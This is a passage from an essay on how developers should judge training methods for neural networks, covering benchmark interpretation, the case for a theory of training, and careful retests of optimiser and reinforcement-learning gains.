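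By these standards, Shazeer's trial of gated layers was exploratory, and so was Sengupta's study, which used the same validation data for tuning and for the final comparison. Boissin and colleagues came closer to confirmatory research when they derived a more exact version of Muon for image networks and found that it did no better. Nguyen observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that successes in deep learning usually come from exploration, and that researchers often revise their conclusions about which method is best when the experimental settings change. Exploration is good for finding candidates, but a developer about to spend a large budget on one has reason to ask for a confirmatory test.

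### What a benchmark score can support

A confirmed score still needs interpretation. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out what else must be true before a score supports any conclusion beyond the average error on new examples from the same source. They borrow their framework from psychological testing, where researchers have long had to justify inferring intelligence from test scores.

| Conclusion | What else has to be true |
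|---|---|
| The model will do as well on other benchmarks | Performance holds up on related problems and data, and one metric is informative about others |
| The model is good at the task in general | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task, its data represent the relevant classes, and its metric reflects success |
| No model could do much better | Researchers tried varied models with enough data and measured the relevant features |
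| People should act on the model's output | The decision rule reflects what is useful, is fair to different groups and has no harmful wider effects |

ImageNet is a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Its metric counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among five guesses, however wrong the other four are, and about a fifth of the images have several plausible labels. The error rate is therefore a poor estimate of how well a model classifies images in general. Rankings of methods carry over to other images much better. Six learning algorithms that had raised ImageNet scores brought similar gains when researchers trained them on ImageNot, a different collection of images. Developers can thus draw safer conclusions about which of two methods is better than about how good either one is.

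Poor scores need to be interpreted with the same care. In a contest to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, using surveys of more than 4,200 families, the best of 160 models scored only 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The models may have had too little data, or the surveys may have left out important facts, so the scores alone don't show that such outcomes are unpredictable. Similarly, a developer who tries ten methods without improving a model hasn't shown that the model is at its limit.

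### Does this slow discovery?

People who choose methods by measured results can object that runs spent explaining an old method could have been spent finding a new one. Each removal test by Khatri and colleagues used up to 16,000 hours of processor time. Hardt adds that anyone who accepts that progress in AI is real must also accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) even look to contests for rigour, although in a 2018 paper quoted by Herrmann and colleagues, Sculley and colleagues had complained that empirical studies had become challenges to be won.

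Rahimi and Recht replied that they wanted the same amount of invention with more justification. A better reply is that a good experimental design can reduce the number of runs needed. In Sengupta's study, each change was present in 16 of the 32 runs and absent from the other 16, so every run contributed to all five comparisons. To get the same precision by testing one change at a time, Sengupta would have needed 16 runs of the baseline and 16 with each change, or 96 in all, and those runs would not have revealed any interactions between changes. This reply works for models small enough to train dozens of times.

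### Which variables should a researcher control?

People who want a theory also object that an experimenter has to keep the important things constant, and can't know what those are without a theory. *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* describes a website whose staff ran experiments on how to get more visitors to sign up. Some of the largest effects turned out to come from server delays, which the staff hadn't been studying. Changing the order of two screens, for instance, had helped by hiding a delay. A delay of 0.3 seconds cut the share of visitors who clicked through by 30%.

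Wentworth answers the objection in *Science in a High-Dimensional World*. Early scientists studying what determines a sled's speed would have had billions of candidates, including the phase of the moon. But if they standardised a dozen things, such as the sled, the slope and the surface, and the sled then reached the same speed every time, nothing else that varied between trials could have mattered. If they could predict the speed to within 1%, everything they left out could account for only that 1%. So experimenters can find the important variables without a theory, by looking for whatever makes apparently identical trials come out differently.

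Machine learning suits this approach unusually well, because a researcher can copy the starting weights and fix the order of the data. Wentworth acknowledges that the approach can miss the effect of a variable that never changes in any of the trials, such as air pressure in the sled experiments. He expects replication in other places to expose some of these variables. If a variable stays constant in every laboratory, he argues, it probably stays constant in ordinary use too, so the results will still hold there. That is reasonable for sleds, but developers of large language models deliberately train models larger than those in their experiments. Repeating trials on small models will not reveal an effect that appears only in large ones.

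## The case for a theory of training

A developer who wants to know how a method will behave in a model larger than any tested so far needs a reason to expect results from smaller models to carry over. A theory of training could provide that reason, but it would take years to build, so its advocates have to show that it is worth the time.

### Understanding as an investment

Wentworth's essay *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* starts with a maze. Most people solve a maze by trying a path, following it while it seems to lead towards the exit, and turning back at dead ends. They could instead look for a chain of walls that crosses the whole maze and has a single gap, which any route across the chain must go through. Finding the chain may take as long as solving the maze, so it is wasted effort for someone who needs only one route. But the chain stays the same when the start and exit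 move, so someone who needs fifty routes can use it every time.

Wentworth also argues that results found by trial and error stop applying when conditions change. A loan company that tests hundreds of advertisements learns which ones work on the people who see them now, and must start again when it advertises somewhere else. If it had instead studied how its customers with poor credit tend to behave, what it learned would probably still apply in the new place.

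Wentworth's claim that the returns on understanding are permanent is only partly true of training methods. It fits a maze, whose walls stay fixed, better than a field that keeps replacing its methods. An account of why Muon works will be worth little if developers stop using Muon. Methods found by trial can also last. Shazeer chose the gated layer by trial in 2020, and developers still use it in far larger models.

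Wentworth also claims that trials compare only the options that somebody thought to test. One reader of the essay objected that genetic algorithms, programs that repeatedly vary and select designs, can be quite creative. The reply was that such a program can find surprising settings for the variables it is given, but can't discover a variable that nobody had noticed. For example, Wen and colleagues could not have produced a twelfth optimiser by tuning their eleven for longer.

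### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Wentworth's evidence that people can optimise something without understanding it comes from an experiment reported in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues asked French students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five trials, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two designs and their speeds.

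The wheels' average speed on the last trial rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. Afterwards the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. Their average score did not improve over the generations; it was 4.60 in the first and 4.47 in the fifth.

In another 14 chains, the students also passed on a written theory, which made no clear difference to the wheels' speed. A wheel goes faster if its weights are close to the axle and if its centre of mass starts high, and the best design balances the two. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor mostly built wheels to match it, and they understood that factor better and the other one worse. A partial theory can therefore narrow a search, a drawback that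 Wentworth leaves out.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a later version of the experiment with 90 participants in Gothenburg and also graded the written theories. The theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels, but quiz scores were related to neither the quality of the theories nor the speed of the wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the quiz was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels but the quiz asked them to compare wheels. The students in the original experiment may therefore have learned more than their flat scores showed, although most of them did well without a full theory.

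Wentworth predicts that people would be more likely to learn the physics if they had to find good settings quickly for many different wheels. Neither experiment tested this, because everyone worked on the same wheel.

The essay also uses manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide, to warn people who distrust unexplained methods. Some South American peoples removed the poison through an elaborate preparation, without knowing the chemistry. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa without the preparation, and people who ate it slowly became ill. Once scientists had identified the cyanide, though, anyone could check whether a new recipe removed it, or breed safer plants. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes the general point that people who copy a technique without knowing the reasons for it can struggle to adapt it when their materials or surroundings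 change.

### When the investment pays

The investment argument can be turned into a rule. Suppose understanding a method costs F once. A developer who chooses by trial pays s for each new setting, meaning any situation that calls for a fresh choice, such as a new model size or dataset. A developer who understands the method still has to run some checks, and pays a smaller amount, u. For n settings, trials alone cost ns and understanding costs F + nu, so understanding is cheaper when

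n > F/(s − u)

In an example with invented figures, tuning by trial takes 40 small training runs per setting, checking a theory's recommendation takes 5, and developing the theory costs as much as 700 runs. The theory breaks even after 700/(40 − 5) = 20 settings.

| Number of settings | Cost of trials alone | Cost with the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 725 |
| 20 | 800 | 800 |
| 60 | 2,400 | 1,000 |

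The research might also fail. If it has a one-in-four chance of producing a usable theory, the expected saving per setting falls to a quarter and the break-even point rises to 80 settings. By this rule, measured selection is therefore better when trials need few resources, when the developer has only a few choices to make, or when nobody knows whether an explanation can be found. Wentworth contrasts a startup with six months of money left, which needs quick results that don't have to last, with a thousand-year-old vampire, who has no use for knowledge that goes out of date.

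The result reverses when trials take much more compute. If tuning a full-size model by trial would take as much compute as 1,000 small runs, the break-even point is 700/995, or about 0.7 uses, so a single use of the theory saves more compute than developing it took. This assumes that the theory is right about models of that size, which the developer doesn't have enough compute to test thoroughly.

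Twenty developers with one setting each would break even on a theory if they shared its cost, but none of them would break even alone. Once someone publishes the theory, the others only need to spend time learning it. A company can therefore be right to choose by trial even when the field would gain from a theory. This is a reason for universities and public funders to take on the work.

Engineers can combine the two approaches or switch between them. According to a reply to a reader's comment on Wentworth's essay, chip designers use automatic search on arithmetic circuits, and mixed approaches are often competitive. The reader had remarked that no one designs a calculator by assembling transistors at random. Engineers can begin with a design they understand and let a search improve it. They can also study a design that a search has found, which is usually easier than starting from nothing,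 so a working example lowers F in the rule.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues set out the most developed case for a theory in April 2026. Their theory, which they call learning mechanics, would describe how a network's weights move under gradients, much as mechanics in physics describes how objects move under forces. They care more about accurately predicting typical runs and overall quantities such as the loss than about worst-case guarantees.

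Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning, and that it remains unclear why Adam and Muon beat plain gradient descent on large language models. In a review from November, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) likewise find that the success of deep learning has far outpaced the theory. Simon and colleagues base their optimism on five lines of evidence.

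Some simplified networks have exact solutions. If a network has no nonlinear steps such as ReLU, it just multiplies its input by one matrix after another. The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and must learn to multiply its input by a target number k. If the weights start out small and equal, and the steps are tiny, their product c = ab follows

dc/dt = 2c(k − c)

The product grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its target k. Starting from c = 0.01, it gets halfway to a target of 4 in about 0.75 units of time and halfway to a target of 1 in about 2.3. With suitable data and starting weights, a larger linear network behaves like many such products growing separately, so it learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. A developer who knows this has a reason not to reject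 a method just because its loss has been flat for a while.

Other results come from imagining that a network is infinitely large, much as physicists derive the gas law for infinitely many particles and apply it to a real container. The result depends on how the theorist scales the output of a layer with N units. Dividing by √N gives a "lazy" network, in which each weight barely moves and no new internal features are learned. Dividing by N gives a "rich" network, whose weights and features both change. Much of the early work used the lazy version, which was easier to solve but left out feature learning, an essential part of real networks. The rich version led to rules for carrying learning rates from small models to large ones.

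The third line of evidence is the simple laws that researchers have found by measurement. Scaling laws are the best known, but nobody can yet calculate their exponents in advance for realistic models. The blogger criticalpoints, who works on this kind of theory, argues in *thoughts on learning mechanics* that doing so would be an excellent test of a theory, because a single exponent depends on the data, the architecture and the training algorithm.

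A law about curvature has a better explanation. In a valley where the loss is ½hw², with weight w and curvature h, the gradient is hw, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηh)w. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. A learning rate of 0.02 should therefore fail wherever the curvature exceeds 100. When researchers trained real networks on all their data at once, the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and then hovered there. Theorists have worked out that training doesn't diverge at that point because the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions. They have no quantitative explanation of why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

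The evidence most immediately useful to developers comes from hyperparameters. In plain stochastic gradient descent, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps often leaves the course of training almost unchanged. For Adam, theory suggests that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size would require doubling the learning rate. A developer who changes the batch size can use these rules to convert the old learning rate and then check it, which takes less compute than a new search.

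Finally, different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Behaviour that many systems share probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them, so a simple theory has a better chance of explaining it. The evidence that networks also develop similar internal representations is weaker, because the result depends on how researchers measure similarity.

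Simon and colleagues want the finished theory to start from the basic equations of training, make quantitative predictions that experiments confirm, and describe the training process, internal representations and final weights together. They also want it to be intuitive, useful and explicit about where it stops applying. No existing result does all of this. The two-weight equation follows from first principles but describes no practical network, and nobody has derived the scaling laws that do.

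### Decades of failed attempts

The obvious objection is that able people have tried to build such a theory for decades. The blogger LawrenceC retells part of that history in *the paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026). Theorists used to look for bounds that said, roughly, that the error on new data exceeds the error on the training data by at most

complexity/√(number of examples)

Complexity here measures how many different patterns a type of network could fit. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues gave training images random labels and found that standard networks could still memorise them. On ImageNet, one network matched the random labels for 95.2% of its training images. Networks that can fit almost anything count as extremely complex, so the bounds gave no useful guarantee about how they would do on new images. Yet the same networks did well on new images when they were trained with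 real labels.

Theorists then tried to bound a network's error on new data by measuring the complexity of the particular network that training had produced. *the other paper that killed deep learning theory* describes how Nagarajan and Kolter tested these bounds in 2019 by training small networks on more and more handwritten digits. As the training data grew, the error on new digits fell, but the bounds on it rose.

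Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, that researchers can now test ideas on them quickly, that more people from more fields are working on the problem, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. The point about testing is the most convincing, because the curvature law came from observing real networks, and theorists could test their explanation of it on the same networks. But LawrenceC, commenting on the post about the 2016 result, complains that researchers in learning mechanics have lowered their ambitions until the work is uninteresting. Theorists have made progress on how training proceeds, but they still can't explain in general why trained networks do so well on new data.

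### Are large models too complicated?

A related objection is that theorists understand only primitive networks, which are far from modern language models. Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory will take a long time, but argue that a theory of one component can be useful before then. As examples, they cite scaling laws, rules for hyperparameters, some newer optimisers, and methods for tracing a model's output to its training data.

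This is their best reply because it is modest and a developer can check it. Scaling laws don't really belong on the list, though, since supporters of measured selection can just as easily cite a fitted curve in support of their own view.

LawrenceC (2026), in *Quick Paper Review*, finds the practical results weak. Engineers told LawrenceC that academic theory of this kind had not helped them with large language models, except in scaling hyperparameters. Even there, someone could have found the rules by experiment or with a toy model.

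Three days later LawrenceC published a partial retraction, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. It traces the hyperparameter rules to earlier work on how signals pass through very wide networks with random weights. LawrenceC had credited the rules to one brilliant person, but now saw them as the product of a research tradition whose results built on each other and whose predictions had held up in practice. That is better evidence for the programme than a single success, because a tradition can be expected to produce more successes. LawrenceC still considers a theory that explains generalisation, architectures and learned features far from established.

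### Behaviour and data

Some critics say that a model's behaviour is what matters, and that equations about weights are too detailed to capture it. Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of behaviour to psychology, and expect all three to be necessary. The comparison is reasonable, but by making it they concede most of the objection. A developer could use the theory directly to lower a model's loss, but training a model to admit its mistakes would require links between the three levels that nobody has built.

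Others think the missing theory is about data. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argues that sophisticated theories of learning have explained so little about leading models that the important complexity must lie elsewhere. The random-label experiment gives this some support, because the networks and images stayed the same and only the labels determined whether there was anything general to learn. LawrenceC answers that the learner matters too, since a rock learns nothing from any data. Simon and colleagues want theories of both, which seems right but makes their project considerably larger. Even criticalpoints, who is sympathetic, has yet to find a satisfying theory of data.

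### Will AI get there first?

Simon and colleagues give three reasons for people to work on theory now, even if AI systems may soon be able to work it out themselves: theory is already useful, breakthroughs will more likely come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand. LawrenceC considers this their weakest answer to an objection, mainly because of doubts about how useful the existing theory is. The prediction about breakthroughs is also unreliable, given how fast AI is improving.

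By the break-even rule, however, AI research could make a theory more worth having, even if it gave people less reason to spend years on one now. Theory is mostly thinking, while trials also use computing time, so AI researchers may reduce the effort of theory more than that of trials. In the invented example, if AI reduced the effort of developing the theory from the equivalent of 700 runs to 140 and nothing else changed, the break-even point would fall from 20 settings to 4. The point about oversight holds whoever does the research, because a theory that no person can follow won't help a person check an AI system's work.

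### Theories of training and reverse-engineering

A theory of training aims to explain why training produces the network it does, while mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what a finished network does by examining its internal parts. Its researchers look for features (what the network's internal signals represent) and circuits (how later layers combine them). For example, they have found that networks trained to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, can represent the numbers with waves of different frequencies. Theorists have since tried to explain why training produces that solution.

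A developer choosing between two methods could use a theory of training to work out, before the run, how to change the learning rate for a wider model or whether the updates are likely to become unstable. The theory would not show what the model had learned about any particular subject. LawrenceC stresses that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms inside a particular network, or of auditing it.

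Reverse-engineering trained networks could help a developer choose between two methods that give equal scores. One image classifier might recognise cows by their shape and the other by the grass behind them, and a developer who discovered this would choose the first. But the developer has to train both networks before inspecting them, so this kind of understanding saves few training runs. The findings may also apply only to the network inspected, and not to the training method in general, unless the same mechanism appears in networks trained with other seeds.

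In the discussion under the review, LawrenceC thinks reverse-engineering has the better practical record and points to toy models of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. These models led to tools for separating the features, and at least one leading AI company uses such tools in production. That is evidence for studying mechanisms, but the tools are more useful for examining models than for choosing how to train them.

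In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) describes a theory that relates training data to the structures that form inside a model, and hopes it will eventually help developers select data that produce the behaviour they want. Hoogland argues that engineers needed the science of steam engines to prevent disasters, whereas LeCun cited steam engines as machines that worked before anyone had the theory.

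Both kinds of research usually begin when someone notices that one method outperforms another. If the difference was only noise, the effort spent explaining it is wasted.

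## Are the measured differences between methods real?

Wen and colleagues list ten recent optimisers whose inventors claimed that they train language models faster than AdamW, usually about twice as fast. Pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text, made up over 95% of the cost of training DeepSeek-V3, so a twofold speedup would save a large developer a lot of money. Yet most developers were still using AdamW in 2025, so either they were wasting a large part of their computing budgets or many of the claims were wrong.

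### A badly tuned baseline

Several of the claims rested on a comparison with AdamW at the settings OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in those settings and found that AdamW could train a model of 100 million weights up to twice as fast. An optimiser that was twice as fast as AdamW at the old settings may therefore have been no better than AdamW with a better learning rate.

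Giving every optimiser the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair, because the best settings differ between optimisers. Lion, which uses only the sign of a running average of gradients, did best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW did best with about 0.1. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimiser separately, in three phases. They measured data in multiples of 20 tokens per weight, a common estimate of the best ratio of data to model size for a fixed computing budget.

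| Phase | Model size (weights) | Data (multiples of 20 tokens per weight) | Settings they tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130, 300 and 520 million | 1 for all; also 2, 4 and 8 for the smallest | All |
| 2 | 300 and 520 million | 2, 4 and 8 | Those that mattered and whose best value shifted with scale |
| 3 | 1.2 billion | 1 to 8 | None directly; they used a formula fitted to the earlier results |

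The formula gives the best value of a setting h for a model with N weights and D tokens of data:

h = αN⁻ᴬD⁻ᴮ + β

None of the optimisers came near a twofold speedup over the tuned AdamW. The fastest, including Muon and SOAP, treat each weight matrix as a whole. Their speedup fell from about 1.4 times on the smallest models to 1.1 times on the largest. Optimisers that adjust each weight separately, as AdamW does, had an average speedup of less than 1.2 times. At 1.2 billion weights, NAdamW, a slight modification of AdamW, was about as fast as Muon. Muon also no longer improved test scores at this size. With the most training data, the AdamW model averaged 67.15% on ten language tests and the Muon model averaged 66.98%.

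The ranking also depended on when in training Wen and colleagues compared the optimisers, and on how much data they used. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and an optimiser that is behind before this happens can finish ahead. A developer who compares half-trained models may therefore pick the wrong optimiser. Muon was the best optimiser with up to four times the standard amount of data, but SOAP and Kron, another matrix-based optimiser, overtook it at eight times.

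Careful researchers can still get the baseline wrong. The inventors of Sophia, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss, tuned AdamW's learning rate. But their software didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower. With shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below 0.5 billion weights.

Tuning matters this much because a small change in loss corresponds to a large change in speed. Qiu and colleagues note that a language model's loss may fall only in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. At a loss of 3, a twofold speedup would then lower the loss by about 0.10, a 1.4-fold speedup by about 0.05 and a 1.1-fold speedup by about 0.014. In the small AdamW run described earlier, a longer warm-up and a smaller batch lowered the loss by 0.035, which is equivalent to a speedup of more than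 1.2 times. That is more than Muon's advantage on the largest models.

### Does Muon's advantage shrink?

Qiu and colleagues suspect that Muon's gains shrank because its settings were poor on the larger models, and some evidence supports this. After the first phase, Wen and colleagues kept adjusting four of AdamW's settings, including its weight decay, but only Muon's learning rate. They fixed Muon's other settings because a single value of each had worked well in all six situations in the first phase. But none of those models had more than 520 million weights, and Qiu and colleagues found that Muon's weight decay should fall in proportion to the width of the network.

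The first team has since come to a similar view. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) link the shrinking gains to the usual practice of keeping weight decay constant. They replaced weight decay with a rule that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed. On models with 1.2 billion weights, Muon with this rule was 20 to 30% faster than AdamW, while ordinary Muon was about 10% faster.

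Some of that gain may come from the rule rather than from Muon, because the comparison used the rule only with Muon. On a public benchmark that counts training steps, Adam reached the target in 4,875 steps with the rule, while AdamW needed 5,625. A fair test of Muon would use the rule with both optimisers.

In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) trained larger models, with 8 to 72 billion weights, on trillions of tokens. SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW, and they kept working well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse. These results count against the earlier forecast that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion weights, but they don't refute it, because the forecast was for much less data. The researchers also carried learning rates from one optimiser to another by matching the size of the updates, which is a weaker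 safeguard than tuning each optimiser separately.

### Two benchmarks with different winners

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) ran a similarly ambitious comparison at about the same time as the first study by Wen and colleagues. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, they trained about 2,900 models of up to 720 million weights. Their best optimisers on the largest models were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower running average of gradients to AdamW, and MARS, which is designed to reduce noise in the gradients. Wen and colleagues had found Muon and SOAP clearly better than MARS.

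Wen and colleagues think batch size explains most of this. A gradient computed from few examples is noisy, so optimisers that smooth out noise should have an advantage when batches are small. The Swiss team did its most thorough tuning with batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while the other team never used batches smaller than 400,000.

This explanation fits MARS badly. In the Swiss team's runs on small models, MARS did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens but came second with batches of 262,000, so it benefited from larger batches. It also came second on the models with 720 million weights, which were trained with batches of a million tokens. Wen and colleagues didn't test AdEMAMix, so their results can't conflict with the Swiss team's on whether it beats Muon.

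Their other explanation, unequal tuning, is more promising. Wen and colleagues found that the best learning rates for models with 520 million weights were mostly between 0.004 and 0.008. The Swiss team used 0.001 to 0.002 on its largest models, partly because those values had worked on smaller models. Wen and colleagues also tuned a separate learning rate for the weights that Muon doesn't handle. Neither team has rerun the other's experiment with these differences removed.

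Changing a few training settings can reverse a comparison between methods. SOAP's inventors reported that it beat AdamW in experiments that took several settings from a popular piece of training software. Semenov and colleagues raised the weight decay, lowered the final learning rate from 10% of its peak to 1%, and dropped an extra term from the loss. With these changes, AdamW beat SOAP on a model with 583 million weights.

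### A contest with rules for tuning

One way to prevent unequal tuning is to include tuning in a competition's rules. In the AlgoPerf competition, teams submit training algorithms, and the organisers measure how quickly each one reaches a target score on several tasks, including translation and speech recognition, on identical hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first round, which had 18 entries from 10 teams.

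In one division, each team supplied one range of settings for every task. The organisers tried five combinations from that range and recorded the fastest. They repeated this procedure five times with new seeds and took the median. They also changed some tasks in ways the teams couldn't see beforehand, and cancelled a team's result on a task if its algorithm failed on the changed version. Distributed Shampoo, another matrix-based optimiser, won. It trained about 28% faster on average than a well-tuned NAdamW.

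The other division allowed no outside tuning. Schedule-Free AdamW, which averages the weights during training instead of gradually lowering the learning rate, won with an 8% speedup and was the only entry to beat the baseline. The gains in both divisions are real by a strict standard, but much smaller than twofold.

On the image classifier ResNet, three entries (including the winner and the baseline) reached the target in at least one of the five repetitions but failed in most of them. If the organisers had run each entry only once, whether these three appeared to succeed would have depended on luck.

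Even a fair contest can lead readers to credit the wrong method. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes a later round without outside tuning, in which an entry labelled AdEMAMix came second of 13. The slower average that AdEMAMix adds to AdamW was set to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps. The average therefore hardly operated, and the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that really used the slower average came twelfth. The leaderboard measured the speed of both programs correctly, but someone had to inspect the second-placed program to find out which method it was running.

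The organisers also tried 100 combinations of settings for each of four optimisers. With the best combination for each task, Muon scored 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51, where a higher score means a faster run. With a single combination for all nine tasks, Muon scored 0.93 and NAdamW 0.99. So Muon is the better choice for a developer who can tune it for the task, but NAdamW is at least as good without that tuning.

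### How luck favours the best score

Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good methods once each, and scores vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best score will be about 1.9 points higher than that method's mean score over many seeds.

| Number of identical methods | Average overestimate of the best one (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
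| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The same thing happens when a researcher tries 20 settings of a new method and only one of the baseline. Even if the two methods are identical and the settings make no difference, the new one will seem about 1.9 points better. Unequal tuning therefore creates a false lead both by leaving the baseline with worse settings and by giving the new method more chances to be lucky.

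The overestimate is smaller when the methods really differ. If their true quality also has a standard deviation of 1 point, about half of the winner's lead over the average is real. If that standard deviation is 3 points, about 90% of the lead is real. The top scorer is still the developer's best guess at the best method, but the size of its lead needs checking.

To check the winner's score, the developer runs that method again with new seeds and discards the original score. The new runs had no part in the choice, so on average their scores match the method's true performance. Averaging the winning run with four new ones would bring back some of the bias and give a score about 0.4 points too high. Rerunning all 20 methods five times each and picking the best average would take 100 runs and still overestimate the winner by about 0.8 points. Rerunning only the winner five times avoids this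 bias and takes 25 runs in total, including the original 20. The baseline needs new runs as well.

New runs still contain ordinary noise. For a true gap of δ points between two methods to equal twice the standard error, each method needs about

n = 8(σ/δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With σ at 1 point, that means 8 runs each for a gap of 1 point and 32 for a gap of half a point. Researchers can often manage with fewer if they start both methods from the same weights and show them the data in the same order, because part of the luck is then common to both.

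Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (*When Does Muon Actually Win?*, 2026) followed nearly all of this advice on small models. They tried 23 combinations of settings for both Muon and AdamW on one seed, then trained each winner on five other seeds with matched starting weights. They fixed all the analysis rules before looking at the test data. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs, across two language tasks and two image tasks, so luck can't explain its advantage for a given amount of data.

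When the methods were given the same amount of time, however, AdamW did 3 to 7% better on both language tasks. Muon's updates took up more than half of the training time in the basic implementation that Akhtar and colleagues used. Wen and colleagues put this overhead at under 10% in good implementations. But a developer who reads that Muon is 1.4 times as fast should check whether the speedup is measured in tokens or hours.

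A real lead in pretraining may also disappear in later training. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data, AdamW models were better than Muon models after fine-tuning, a shorter phase of training on more specific data. By contrast, *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports that, at 1.2 billion weights and eight times the standard amount of data, models trained with Muon throughout solved an average of 33.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 27.8% for AdamW throughout. The repeated runs varied the seed only in fine-tuning, so these averages don't account for chance differences in pretraining. Both studies could be right if AdamW overtakes Muon only with still more data.

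For pretraining loss, tuning is usually a bigger worry than random seeds. The loss in Shazeer's repeated runs of gated layers varied by 0.003 to 0.010. That is small compared with the 0.05 difference in loss that corresponds to a 1.4-fold speedup, but not compared with the 0.014 for a 1.1-fold speedup. Luck matters much more when researchers score finished models on short tests.

### Retesting gains from reinforcement learning

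In early 2025, many groups used reinforcement learning to make small language models better at mathematics, and several reported large gains. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested the resulting models under uniform conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*.

A popular test, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a different score each time. If a model had a 30% chance of answering each question correctly, its score would have a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7/30), or about 8.4 points. In practice the standard deviation is usually lower, because a model nearly always solves some questions and never solves others. Hardware also made a difference, with one model's score varying by up to 8 points between computer clusters.

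Hochlehnert and colleagues gave each model the test ten times and averaged the scores. They did the same with AIME'25, a newer test that developers had had less chance to tune for. The table shows the starting model, DeepSeek's R1-Distill with 1.5 billion weights, and three models that other groups made from it by reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME'24, % correct (standard deviation) | AIME'25, % correct (standard deviation) |
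|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, the starting model | 28.7 (4.8) | 22.3 (5.2) |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 (6.0) | 21.3 (4.2) |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 (4.3) | 27.0 (3.7) |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 (6.6) | 30.3 (4.3) |

The Open-RS models' reported gains of 10 to 15% on this kind of test vanished when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested them. DeepScaleR's gains held up at about 8 points on both tests, which is more than three standard errors when each average comes from ten attempts. Hochlehnert and colleagues say that FastCuRL's improvement didn't carry over significantly to the newer test. That seems a little harsh, since it gained 4.7 points there, or about 2.3 standard errors. But they retested nine models made from R1-Distill, and luck could easily produce one result of that size.

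Reinforcement learning did better on models with less prior training. A method called Oat-Zero raised the score of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model from 51.7% to 73.5% on a test of 500 questions, far more than noise could explain. But the version that Qwen's developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 74.7%, so whether the method counts as a success depends on which model is the baseline.

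Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests but not the training, so their results can show whether a particular model is better, but not whether the same method would produce a better model next time. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports fine-tuning a 35-billion-weight model three times, changing only the seed, and getting average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation of 4.4 points was larger than the effect of any change to the data or method that the researchers tested. But *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used reinforcement learning on programming problems, reports a standard deviation of half a point or less across three seeds for a 32-billion-weight model. Developers therefore have to measure the noise in their own project because they can't rely on an estimate from another.

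### Did measurement mislead the field or correct it?

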